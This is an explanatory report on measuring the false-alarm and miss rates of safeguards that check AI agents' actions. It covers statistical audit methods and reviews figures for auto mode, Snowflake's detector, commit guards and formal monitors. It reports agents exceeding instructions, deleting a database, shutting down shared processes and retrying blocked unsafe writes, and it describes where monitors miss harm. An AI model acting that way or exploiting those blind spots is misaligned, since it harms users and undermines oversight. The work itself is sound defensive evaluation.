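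As when setting thresholds, the team's harmless examples should include flagged actions that turned out to be harmless. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that judge whole runs, not single actions, and finds that 39 to 58 percent of their alarms were false. The easiest safe runs to collect are those a monitor passed, but they may not resemble the safe runs it flags.

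Yan and colleagues adjust for this difference and train a model, without any labelled alarms, to put likely false alarms at the front of the review queue. When reviewers could check only 5 percent of the alarms, the model found a third more false alarms than the best of eight existing methods. This could help a team find out what its monitor gets wrong. But false alarms are more common at the front of the queue than in the rest of it, so their share there can't serve as an estimate for all alarms.

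Staging harmful actions lets evaluators measure the miss rate, but only for the kinds of harm they thought to stage. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 generated attempts to leak data, but 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond its instructions. Caldwell and colleagues instead gave agents tasks whose most direct solution crossed a stated limit, and let the agents choose what to do. Any violations were therefore chosen by the agents rather than staged, and harmless calls from the same runs could be used to measure false positives. The share of violations, 7.7 percent, still depends on how tempting the tasks were.

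Incident logs contain real harm, but few cases. Anthropic's 52 came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. The small number also leaves a wide margin of error. For a measured rate r in n cases, the Wilson 95 percent interval is

[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

A safeguard that missed 9 of the 52 actions it should have caught has a measured miss rate of 17 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Narrowing that interval to about 5 points either side would take roughly 220 cases.

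The 6.6 percent that Anthropic reports for the classifier's first pass isn't a whole number of the 52 cases, so the figures may be averages over repeated runs. Repeating the runs wouldn't narrow the interval much, because most of the uncertainty comes from which cases happened to be in the set.

### Auditing the actions that the system allowed

To find misses that nobody staged or reported, a team has to review a random sample of unflagged actions. If the true share of harmful actions among them is r, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when r is about 3/n, so if the team finds none, the 95 percent upper bound on r is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that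 never appeared in a trial.

To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged actions are harmful, the team needs about 30,000 reviews that find no harmful actions. At five minutes each, that takes 2,500 hours. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that the meaning of a zero count also depends on how thoroughly people looked. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful actions, the upper bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n, and the team needs 60,000 such reviews.

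Smaller audits can be falsely reassuring because they may find no misses even when there are some. The earlier system caught 83 harmful actions in 100,000 and missed 17. A random audit of 3,000 unflagged actions would find none of the 17 about 60 percent of the time. The upper bound on the share of unflagged actions that are harmful would then be 1 in 1,000, which allows for about 100 misses, or a miss rate of 55 percent.

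The team can find more misses with the same effort by sampling heavily just below the threshold, where harmful actions should be more common if the score predicts harm. In the next invented example, the company takes 1,000,000 actions and reviews every flagged action, plus 5,000 of the rest.

| Score | Actions | Reviewed | Found harmful | Each stands for | Estimated harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
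| 0.40 or more (flagged) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 800 | 1 | 800 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 24 | 5 | 120 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 80,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Below 0.15 | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

Within each band the company picks actions at random, so each reviewed action stands for the number of actions in the band divided by the number reviewed. The estimated number of misses is

Σ (actions in band × harmful found / reviewed) = 120 + 80 + 0 = 200

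The estimated miss rate is 20 percent, or 200 misses out of 1,000. The same table gives a base rate of 0.1 percent, a false positive rate of 0.42 percent and a precision of 16 percent. Without the reweighting, the company would count 25 misses against 800 catches and report a miss rate of 3 percent. If there were 200 misses, 5,000 reviews spread evenly over all unflagged actions would have found one miss on average.

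The estimate is least certain in the last band. By the rule of three, its 900,000 actions could include as many as 2,700 harmful ones. Finding one harmful action in the reviewed sample would have added 900 to the estimate and raised the miss rate to 58 percent. To limit the possible misses in this band to 200, reviewers would have to check 13,500 actions and find none harmful. The company can't ignore low scores, because an attack that none of its checks recognises will score close to zero.

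Cronin and Vickers make the same criticism of the medical correction. In their example, finding one diseased patient with a normal scan instead of two lowers the miss rate from 23 to 13 percent. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10 percent had their true condition checked. Its estimate of how well the test ranked patients was about as imprecise as one from a study of 100 patients who were all checked.

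A more refined design also varies the chance of selection within each band. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) pick cases more often when the classifier's score suggests an error, then divide each result by the case's chance of selection relative to uniform sampling. They tested this on ordinary classifiers, not agent safeguards, and estimated the overall error rate.

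On a set of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way were as useful as about 900 chosen at random. The gain depends on the score and the bands. On breast cancer data, sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding bands made it 1.65 times as efficient as random. On a second set of digits, adding bands reduced the efficiency from 3.4 to 2.2 times that of random sampling. Every action must have some chance of selection, because reweighting cannot make up for a group that nobody sampled.

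### Working back from the flag rate

The Rogan-Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on disease screening, avoids most of this labelling if the error rates are already known. The flag rate F combines caught harmful actions and false alarms, so a team can solve for the base rate p:

p = (F − f) / (1 − m − f)

where f is the false positive rate and m is the miss rate. In the first running example, F is 2.78 percent, f is 2 percent and m is 20 percent. The formula gives 0.0078/0.78, or exactly 1 percent.

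The formula gives unreliable estimates of the base rate when harm is rare, because the flag rate is then close to the false positive rate. Suppose 0.1 percent of actions are harmful, the false positive rate is 0.4 percent and the miss rate is 17 percent. The flag rate is then 0.483 percent. If the team measured the false positive rate from 40 flags in 10,000 harmless actions, its 95 percent interval runs from 0.29 to 0.54 percent. Putting those two values into the formula gives base rates of 0.23 percent and −0.07 percent. The second is impossible, and because the range includes zero, the team can't rule out that none of the agent's actions are harmful.

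The estimate is circular if the team presumes that ordinary traffic is harmless and takes its false positive rate from that same traffic. F and f are then equal, and the formula always gives a base rate of zero.

Researchers in other fields face the same difficulty. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV. After correction for misclassification, the estimate was 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from the estimate of the test's false positive rate, which was based on only 32 uninfected people. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports that one reanalysis of an antibody survey in Santa Clara County, conducted early in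 the COVID-19 pandemic, put the infected share between 0 and 2.1 percent.

The formula is also used to correct estimates from AI judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines it with a method for allocating human labels that shortens the confidence interval. But the correction can't make up for too few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had only three labelled examples of made-up items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

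This limits how far an AI judge could replace the human audit. Suppose a judge examines all 995,000 unflagged actions in the audit example and wrongly labels 1 percent of the harmless ones harmful. It would report nearly 10,000 harmless actions as misses, alongside at most 200 real misses. Misestimating that 1 percent error rate by 0.01 percentage points would change the estimated number of real misses by about 100.

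### Turning a score into a probability

Once a team has labels, it can estimate how likely harm is at each score. Logistic fitting assumes a curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

The fitting program chooses the a and b that make the labels most likely. Isotonic fitting assumes only that the probability of harm never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled actions by score and counts each harmful one as 1 and each harmless one as 0. It then merges neighbouring groups wherever the lower-scoring group has the higher average, until the averages never fall. With audit data, both methods have to weight each action by the number of actions it represents.

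In the audit example, the estimated risk is 16 percent for flagged actions, 0.8 percent for scores from 0.30 to 0.40, 0.1 percent for scores from 0.15 to 0.30, and zero below 0.15. These averages rise with the score, so isotonic fitting on the four bands would leave them unchanged. At the earlier costs of $5 for a review and $5,000 for a harmful action, a review breaks even when the risk is 0.1 percent. Reviewing all 15,000 actions between 0.30 and 0.40 would cost $75,000 and prevent about $600,000 of harm, so the company's threshold is too high.

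The two methods give different risk estimates at the lowest scores. At a score of 0.10, a logistic curve through the midpoints of the two bands from 0.15 to 0.40 gives a risk of about 1 in 8,000, while the isotonic estimate is zero. Both estimates are weakly supported. The logistic estimate extrapolates to scores where the audit found no harmful actions, and the isotonic estimate assumes that the risk is zero because a sample of 1,000 contained none.

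The number of harmful examples limits the precision of either method, however many harmless ones there are. For a simple rate, 25 harmful examples give a margin of error of about 40 percent of the estimate, 100 give about 20 percent, and 400 give about 10 percent. The 24 harmful examples scoring between 0.30 and 0.40 imply a true risk of about 0.5 to 1.2 percent in that band, which is clearly above break-even. The band below has only one harmful example, so its true risk could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 0.6 percent.

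Logistic fitting is usually safer than isotonic fitting with a few dozen harmful examples, because it estimates only two numbers. Isotonic fitting on individual actions gives a probability of exactly zero to every score below the lowest harmful example. If the highest-scoring labelled action is harmful, it also gives a probability of 100 percent to any action that scores at least as high.

### When the estimates expire

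A fitted curve describes the actions the team labelled. A new model may write longer commands or take more initiative, a new tool may get high ratings for routine work, and new users may ask for different things. Each of these can change the base rate, the distribution of scores or the meaning of a given score. The alarm thresholds in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) come from harmless cases, as conformal thresholds do, so both can lose their guarantee after such a change.

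*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows that a threshold's false positive rate can rise sharply on new tasks. It tests a safeguard that uses text similarity to score agents' replies, not their actions. At the chosen threshold, it flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models. The rule of three would put the false positive rate below 1.6 percent. On new legitimate tasks, the same threshold flagged 7.8 percent of one model's replies and 36 percent of the other's. The new tasks differed in both request wording and source format, so the experiment can't show which change was responsible.

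Smaller changes can also raise the false alarm rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that thresholds that flagged 1 percent of the harmless prompts in one public chat collection flagged 2.0 to 3.6 percent of those in another. These were prompts to chatbots, but a team that opens its agent tool to a second department could see a similar rise.

Reusing old error rates is especially risky when comparing two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used the same AI judges to mark two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.18 for the first model and 1.53 for the second, where 1 is no better than guessing and 2 is perfect. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with shared error rates made the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. A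 company that measures its safeguard's error rates on one agent and applies them to the next could likewise conclude that the riskier agent is safer.

The most direct way to notice such a shift is to keep auditing a small random sample of actions after every change. If the score still ranks actions well and only the overall level of risk has changed, the team can keep b and re-estimate a, which takes fewer labels than a new fit but still requires some new harmful examples. A change in the flag rate is easier to observe, but the team can't tell from it alone whether the agent has become more dangerous or its harmless work has started to look different.

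## Measured false positives and misses in agent systems

Hardly anyone has published false positives and misses for a weighted action score, measured against independent labels. Fernandez, AEGIS, Ascend, and Satta Chiris and Mishra all give formulas for scoring single actions, but none of them reports these measurements. Fernandez's Experiment 11 reports false denials, but only to compare one setting of his protocol with another. Most of the measured error rates come from other kinds of safeguard, mainly language models that judge actions directly.

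### Weighted scores

The closest results for weighted scores concern whole skills, plans or agents. The skill score of Hossain, Puppala and colleagues misclassified none of 100 skills, but the labels came from the marketplace's own review system. On 200 separately written plans, the *NEXUS* monitor's rules and fitted score together allowed 14 percent of the plans that needed intervention and stopped 46 percent of the plans that should have run.

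*KYA*, whose weighted score rates a whole agent, reports a detection rate of 89 percent. Its developer ran 1,200 attack prompts from two open-source testing tools, PyRIT and Garak, covering prompt injection, data theft, impersonation, jailbreaks and attempts to gain extra capabilities. The system blocked or logged 1,068 of them. Most of the other 132 were elaborate prompt injections spread over several turns. Attacks that are only logged still go ahead, so the system failed to stop at least 11 percent of the attacks.

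The developer presents the 89 percent as a result for the component that watches for misbehaviour while an agent runs, not for the whole system. He reports no false positive rate alongside it, and a system that blocked every prompt would have scored 100 percent. He also ran a matched control in which an agent delegated work to harmless agents. It produced no false alarms, but it tested only the penalty for risky delegation.

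He also applied the score to one real incident, in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a database in July 2025. He reconstructed the agent's setup from the public account and got a score of 91, which counts as critical, so the default policy would have asked a person to approve the deletion. But three of *KYA*'s six example agents also count as critical, so one correct classification isn't enough to judge how well the score separates dangerous agents from merely powerful ones.

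### Auto mode on Anthropic's own data

Auto mode in Claude Code uses a model to check actions, without a weighted score, and Anthropic has published more error rates for it than most developers have for their systems. In March 2026, Anthropic reported separate rates for the fast first stage and for both stages together. The tests included 1,000 generated leaks, such as posts of sensitive data to outside addresses, code sent to untrusted repositories, and passwords hidden in web links.

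| | False positives on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 generated leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage would raise 850 false alarms, and the second stage would clear about 810 of them. The second stage also lets through about 11 percent of the overeager actions that the first stage caught.

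If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, the second stage avoids about 8,100 false alarms per 100,000 actions but lets through about 10 more harmful ones. It therefore saves money only if a miss costs less than about 780 times as much as a false alarm. At the earlier costs of $5 for a review and $5,000 for a harmful action, the first stage alone would be slightly cheaper. The break-even figure is rough because the rise in misses amounts to only about five of the 52 actions.

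In auto mode, though, a false alarm is usually much less disruptive than a human review. The denial goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent tries another way. The system escalates to a person only after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. A false positive rate of 8.5 percent would often trigger one of those limits.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier might accept this as permission to overwrite the change's history. This corresponds to the invented company's irreversibility check working and its instruction mismatch check failing. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed the problems it caused elsewhere.

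The classifier did worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the tools' outputs. With only the tool calls as input, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Including the user's messages therefore prevents false alarms, but many misses occur because those messages appear to authorize the action.

The 0.4 percent figure assumes that all the traffic was harmless, and it is also unclear which calls it covers. File reads and edits inside the project skip the classifier, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include them. If half of the calls skipped the classifier, the false positive rate among the calls it judged would be 0.8 percent.

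A later figure is even harder to interpret because false alarms alone could account for it. In August, Anthropic reported that about 10 percent of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and offered this as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. But at a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm if errors are independent.

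### People reviewing the same commands

The obvious alternative to a classifier is a person, but people approve nearly everything. Anthropic's figure for approved permission prompts rose from 93 percent in March to 97 percent by August. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, which is more suggestive of carelessness.

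Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure directly how much attention people pay to permission prompts. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Approving the prompt did no harm, because only its text had changed. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent.

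Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding these testers to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. They caught 15 percent of the commands that auto mode caught, but only 5 percent of those it missed. The share of dangerous commands they blocked also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

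The study's most serious limit is that it gives no false positive rate for the testers or the classifier, so a tester who rejected every prompt would have had a perfect score. The testers also had no code of their own at stake, and might have read a command more carefully if it targeted their own production server. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many of auto mode's known misses depend on what the user meant. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89 percent mostly describes how the classifier handles those few.

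Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it makes the classifier, commissioned the study and cited it when it made auto mode the default. News coverage such as Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* repeats the company's figures and adds no independent measurement.

Three other results from the same announcement are weaker evidence about error rates:

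- Anthropic had a model regrade sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The shares also depend on how many harmless sessions of each kind the pipeline flags.
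- Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Part of this improvement came from attacks that Anthropic had already seen. On those it hadn't, the new version caught about half of the previous misses and missed about 2 percent of the previous catches. Anthropic doesn't report the effect on false positives.
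- Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack agents through content they read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. But only about 0.09 percent succeeded against recent Claude models without it, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop.

The Trajectory Labs test is more informative about OpenAI's comparable feature, Auto-review. The attacks succeeded 19 percent of the time against the model GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8 percent of the time with Auto-review on, a reduction of about 69 percent. However, OpenAI has since released a new version.

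### Ambiguous requests

The worst result for auto mode comes from an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 requests for work on servers and software deployments. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves open exactly what to act on, how far the effects may spread or how much risk is acceptable. They judged each of the 253 resulting actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the harmful ones (95 percent confidence interval 73.8 to 87.4 percent).

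Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account, includes the counts and implies a false positive rate of 19.8 percent. Combining those counts with the rates for the 160 actions that reached the classifier gives the full breakdown.

| | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
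| Skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode blocked 19.0 percent of the harmful actions and 19.8 percent of the harmless ones. Its precision was 55 percent, and 56 percent of all the actions were harmful, so blocking one action in five at random would have worked about as well.

This is far from Anthropic's figures of 0.4 and 17 percent. Part of the gap comes from edits to project files, which skip the classifier because users can undo them through version control. But agents can sometimes do with an edit what they would normally do with a command. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available for clean-up tasks, agents edited the files that record the system's state, and auto mode missed 92.9 percent of the harmful actions on those tasks. In total, 51 of the 115 misses skipped the classifier. Counting only the actions the classifier reviewed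 lowers the miss rate to 70.3 percent, so the skipped actions explain about 11 points of the gap, but it also raises the false positive rate to 31.9 percent.

The choice of tasks probably explains much more of the difference. Anthropic measured false positives on its employees' everyday work, in which most calls are plainly harmless. Ji and colleagues wrote requests whose limits are unclear, and Anthropic found that its classifier makes mistakes on such requests. Ji and colleagues also attribute the difference to the workload and say the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

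The measured error rates also depend on how actions are labelled, and the right label is unclear when the request is ambiguous. According to Machine Heart, a Claude Opus model labelled the actions and people verified the labels. Each of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions was bad enough that someone objected. A stricter standard would count more borderline actions as harmful, and many of these would be misses.

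Poor labels could produce the pattern in the table. If the labels were unrelated to real harm, any safeguard would appear to block harmful and harmless actions equally often. A classifier that can't judge the scope of a request would produce the same result. A second, independent set of labels would help show which explanation is right.

### Commands that look identical

Sometimes the text of a command isn't enough to judge whether it is safe. For example, `make clean` normally deletes temporary build files, but it can delete a project's source code if someone has written its instructions that way. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 pairs of coding tasks built around this problem. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and command, but in one of them the tool that the command runs deletes or overwrites a protected file.

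An approver that is given only the request and the command gets the same input for both tasks, so apart from random variation, it blocks both or neither. Its false positive rate on these pairs therefore equals the share of harmful commands it catches, and changing the weights or thresholds cannot improve one without worsening the other. A composite score would have the same limit if all its checks used only the command.

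Wu and colleagues compared six existing systems with their own, which runs each command in a sandbox and gives a language model a short report of the effects. The system keeps the changes if the model approves them and otherwise restores the earlier state. Dangerous tasks ended in harm 7.8 percent of the time with this system and 35.3 to 94.1 percent with the others. It blocked 1 percent of the matching harmless tasks. On another benchmark of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7 percent of tasks with their system and 14.8 to 21.2 percent with the existing ones.

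One of the six was auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result doesn't measure Anthropic's product as sold. Auto mode's design does make these tasks hard, because Anthropic removes tool outputs from the classifier's input. The classifier wouldn't see the contents of a build file even if the agent had just read it.

These are rates of harmful outcomes, not miss rates, since an agent may avoid the harm without the safeguard. Wu and colleagues also tested their own method and ran each task only once. The method suits local files better than emails or payments, because a sandbox can't undo a message once it has been sent. They cut off the network to prevent this, but that also blocks any action that needs an outside service.

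### Authorized work that resembles an attack

The data company Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions that its own detector had flagged. The detector uses a model to look at whole sessions for signs that someone is using an agent for a cyberattack.

| Finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| Needs more context | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorized engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

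Precision was therefore at least 3.4 percent, and would be 8 percent if every unresolved case turned out to be real. The review covered only flagged sessions, so it can't be used to calculate a false positive rate or a miss rate. Snowflake warns against treating the numbers as accuracy in production, because the detector selected the sessions and the reviewers applied a conservative standard.

Most of the flagged sessions involved defensive security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks, analysis of monitoring data or code optimisation. An engineer checking which accounts can read a database may run the same queries as an intruder looking for a way in. Snowflake found that neither the technique nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing who had asked for the work and whether they had permission. If confidence is a poor guide, raising the threshold enough to remove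 the false alarms will also remove real detections.

The invented company's score would also work poorly on the same cases. The engineer's queries and the intruder's would get the same values for irreversibility, data sensitivity and outside destination. Only instruction mismatch could differ, and it can change the score by at most 0.25.

A separate account from Snowflake describes a two-stage detector that does use roles and permissions. In a three-week trial covering about 6,000 sessions of authorized attack testing, the first stage found risky activity by every participant. After accounting for what the testers were allowed to do, the system raised no alerts.

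Snowflake also ran the detector on about 12,000 records of agent activity by ordinary engineers, which it intended as harmless examples. The detector flagged three people. In two cases the agent was doing development work that resembled a network scan. The third was a real incident, in which the agent had shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. One correct flag out of three is a much higher rate than 21 out of 610, but the sample is tiny and counts people instead of sessions.

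In daily use, the detector flags fewer than 0.2 percent of about 18,000 records a day, or fewer than 36. In the trials, three other models checked every record, including those the detector had cleared, and people settled the disagreements. These checks could have produced an estimate of the miss rate, but Snowflake doesn't publish one.

### Checks with fixed rules

Deterministic checks avoid the variability of a model's judgment, but they also make mistakes. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies commit guards, which check that an agent's change to a database is still safe at the moment it takes effect. For example, an agent might decide to publish a data snapshot after reading that it passed validation. Publishing is still safe if someone adds an audit note in the meantime, but not if the snapshot fails a new validation.

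The researchers tested 16 operations, making harmless and harmful changes just before each write. They compared three main guards.

| What makes the guard block | Harmless changes blocked | Unsafe writes in the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 0% |
| The record has changed | 80% | 0% |
| A stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 0% |

The 80 percent rate comes from the test's design. Four fifths of the harmless changes altered the record itself, and the guard blocked all of those and none of the others. In a real database, the rate would depend on how often other people make harmless edits to the same records.

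The guard with stated conditions had perfect results in the main test only because that test contained no hazards outside those conditions. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that the conditions leave out, such as deleting a file that another job has just started to use, and the guard missed all five in every trial. The two cruder guards stopped three of the five because they react to any change in the record, whether or not anyone foresaw the danger. A hard rule in front of a composite score also misses hazards that its conditions leave out.

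The guard that checks for changes to the record also needs the record's version number from a reliable source. When it used the number the agent supplied, it allowed unsafe writes in 4.9 percent of decisions, because some models supplied a different number from the one they had received.

The message an agent receives after a correct block also affects whether it tries the unsafe action again. Agents retried the unsafe write after 48.2 percent of blocks when the message said only that the version had changed, but after 1.6 percent when it named the failed condition and gave the current value. A clear explanation could therefore reduce repeated flags in a scoring system as well as in a database.

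Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested formal monitors, which compare a record of events with rules written in mathematical logic, in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They wrote five rules, including one that requires approval before any payment, and applied them to recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark. At least one rule fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs, a false positive rate of 29.3 percent. The rules also fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks, so the miss rate was 29.9 percent.

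The false alarms come mostly from a mismatch between the rules and the benchmark. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and can't approve anything later, so the payment rule fires on every payment. In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97 percent of the successful attacks but also fired on 79 percent of the harmless runs. In the travel tasks, which involve few payments or outgoing messages, they caught 17 percent of the successful attacks and fired on 11 percent of the harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the overall rate suitable for choosing runs for human review, but not for blocking.

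A more specific rule, which fired only on payments to an account that hadn't appeared in earlier account data, did better. It reduced false alarms on 25 harmless banking runs from 11 to 6, while the share of attacks it caught fell from 79 to 70 percent.

But the new rule relied on a trustworthy record. When the researchers planted one line that made the attacker's account look familiar, the rule stopped firing on 94 percent of the runs it had flagged. They fixed this by accepting only answers to lookups that the agent had made, which added no false alarms. A test without an attacker who knew about the rule would have missed this weakness.

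### Which figures to compare

The table lists the main results. The unit of each rate matters because a rate per run counts each run once, no matter how many of its actions trigger the safeguard.

| System and type | Unit counted | Source of labels | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode in March (model classifier) | Tool call | Traffic presumed harmless; actions that someone denied or flagged | 0.4% | 17% |
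| Auto mode in the tester study (model classifier) | Planted command | Dangerous by design | Not measured | 11% |
| Paid testers (people) | Planted command | Dangerous by design | Not measured | 86% |
| Auto mode on ambiguous requests (allow rules and model classifier) | Action that changes something | A model's labels, verified by people | 19.8% | 81.0% |
| The same, without actions that skip the classifier | Action that changes something | A model's labels, verified by people | 31.9% | 70.3% |
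| Sandbox approver (model that sees effects) | Task | Pairs built to be harmful or harmless | 1.0% | 7.8% ended in harm |
| Snowflake's detector (model) | Session | Internal review of flagged sessions | Unknown; 92% of flags were authorized work | Unknown |
| Guard on record changes (fixed rule) | Database write | Scripted changes | 80% | 0% in the main test |
| Guard on stated conditions (fixed rules) | Database write | Scripted changes | 0% | 0% in the main test; all five extra hazards |
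| Formal monitor (fixed rules) | Run | Benchmark's labels | 29.3% | 29.9% |
| *NEXUS* (rules and fitted score) | Plan | Plans written for the test | 46% | 14% |
| *KYA* (weighted agent score and action gates) | Attack prompt | Attacks by design | Not measured | At least 11% |

The fairest comparisons are between results from the same study. The testers and auto mode judged the same commands, so their miss rates, 86 percent for the testers and 11 percent for auto mode, are comparable. The two guards checked the same database changes, and the two rows for ambiguous requests differ only in which actions they include.

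Auto mode's miss rates of 11, 17 and 81 percent come from different commands and labels, and probably from different versions of the classifier. A team's miss rate might be near the lower two figures if its users give precise instructions, and closer to 81 percent if they write vague requests such as "tidy up the old servers".

Auto mode's 0.4 percent also can't be compared directly with the formal monitor's 29.3 percent. Auto mode's rate is per call, and if errors were independent, a run of 87 harmless calls would have about a 29 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Even after that conversion, auto mode's figure would describe programmers' ordinary work, while the monitor's would describe a benchmark in which nobody can approve a payment.
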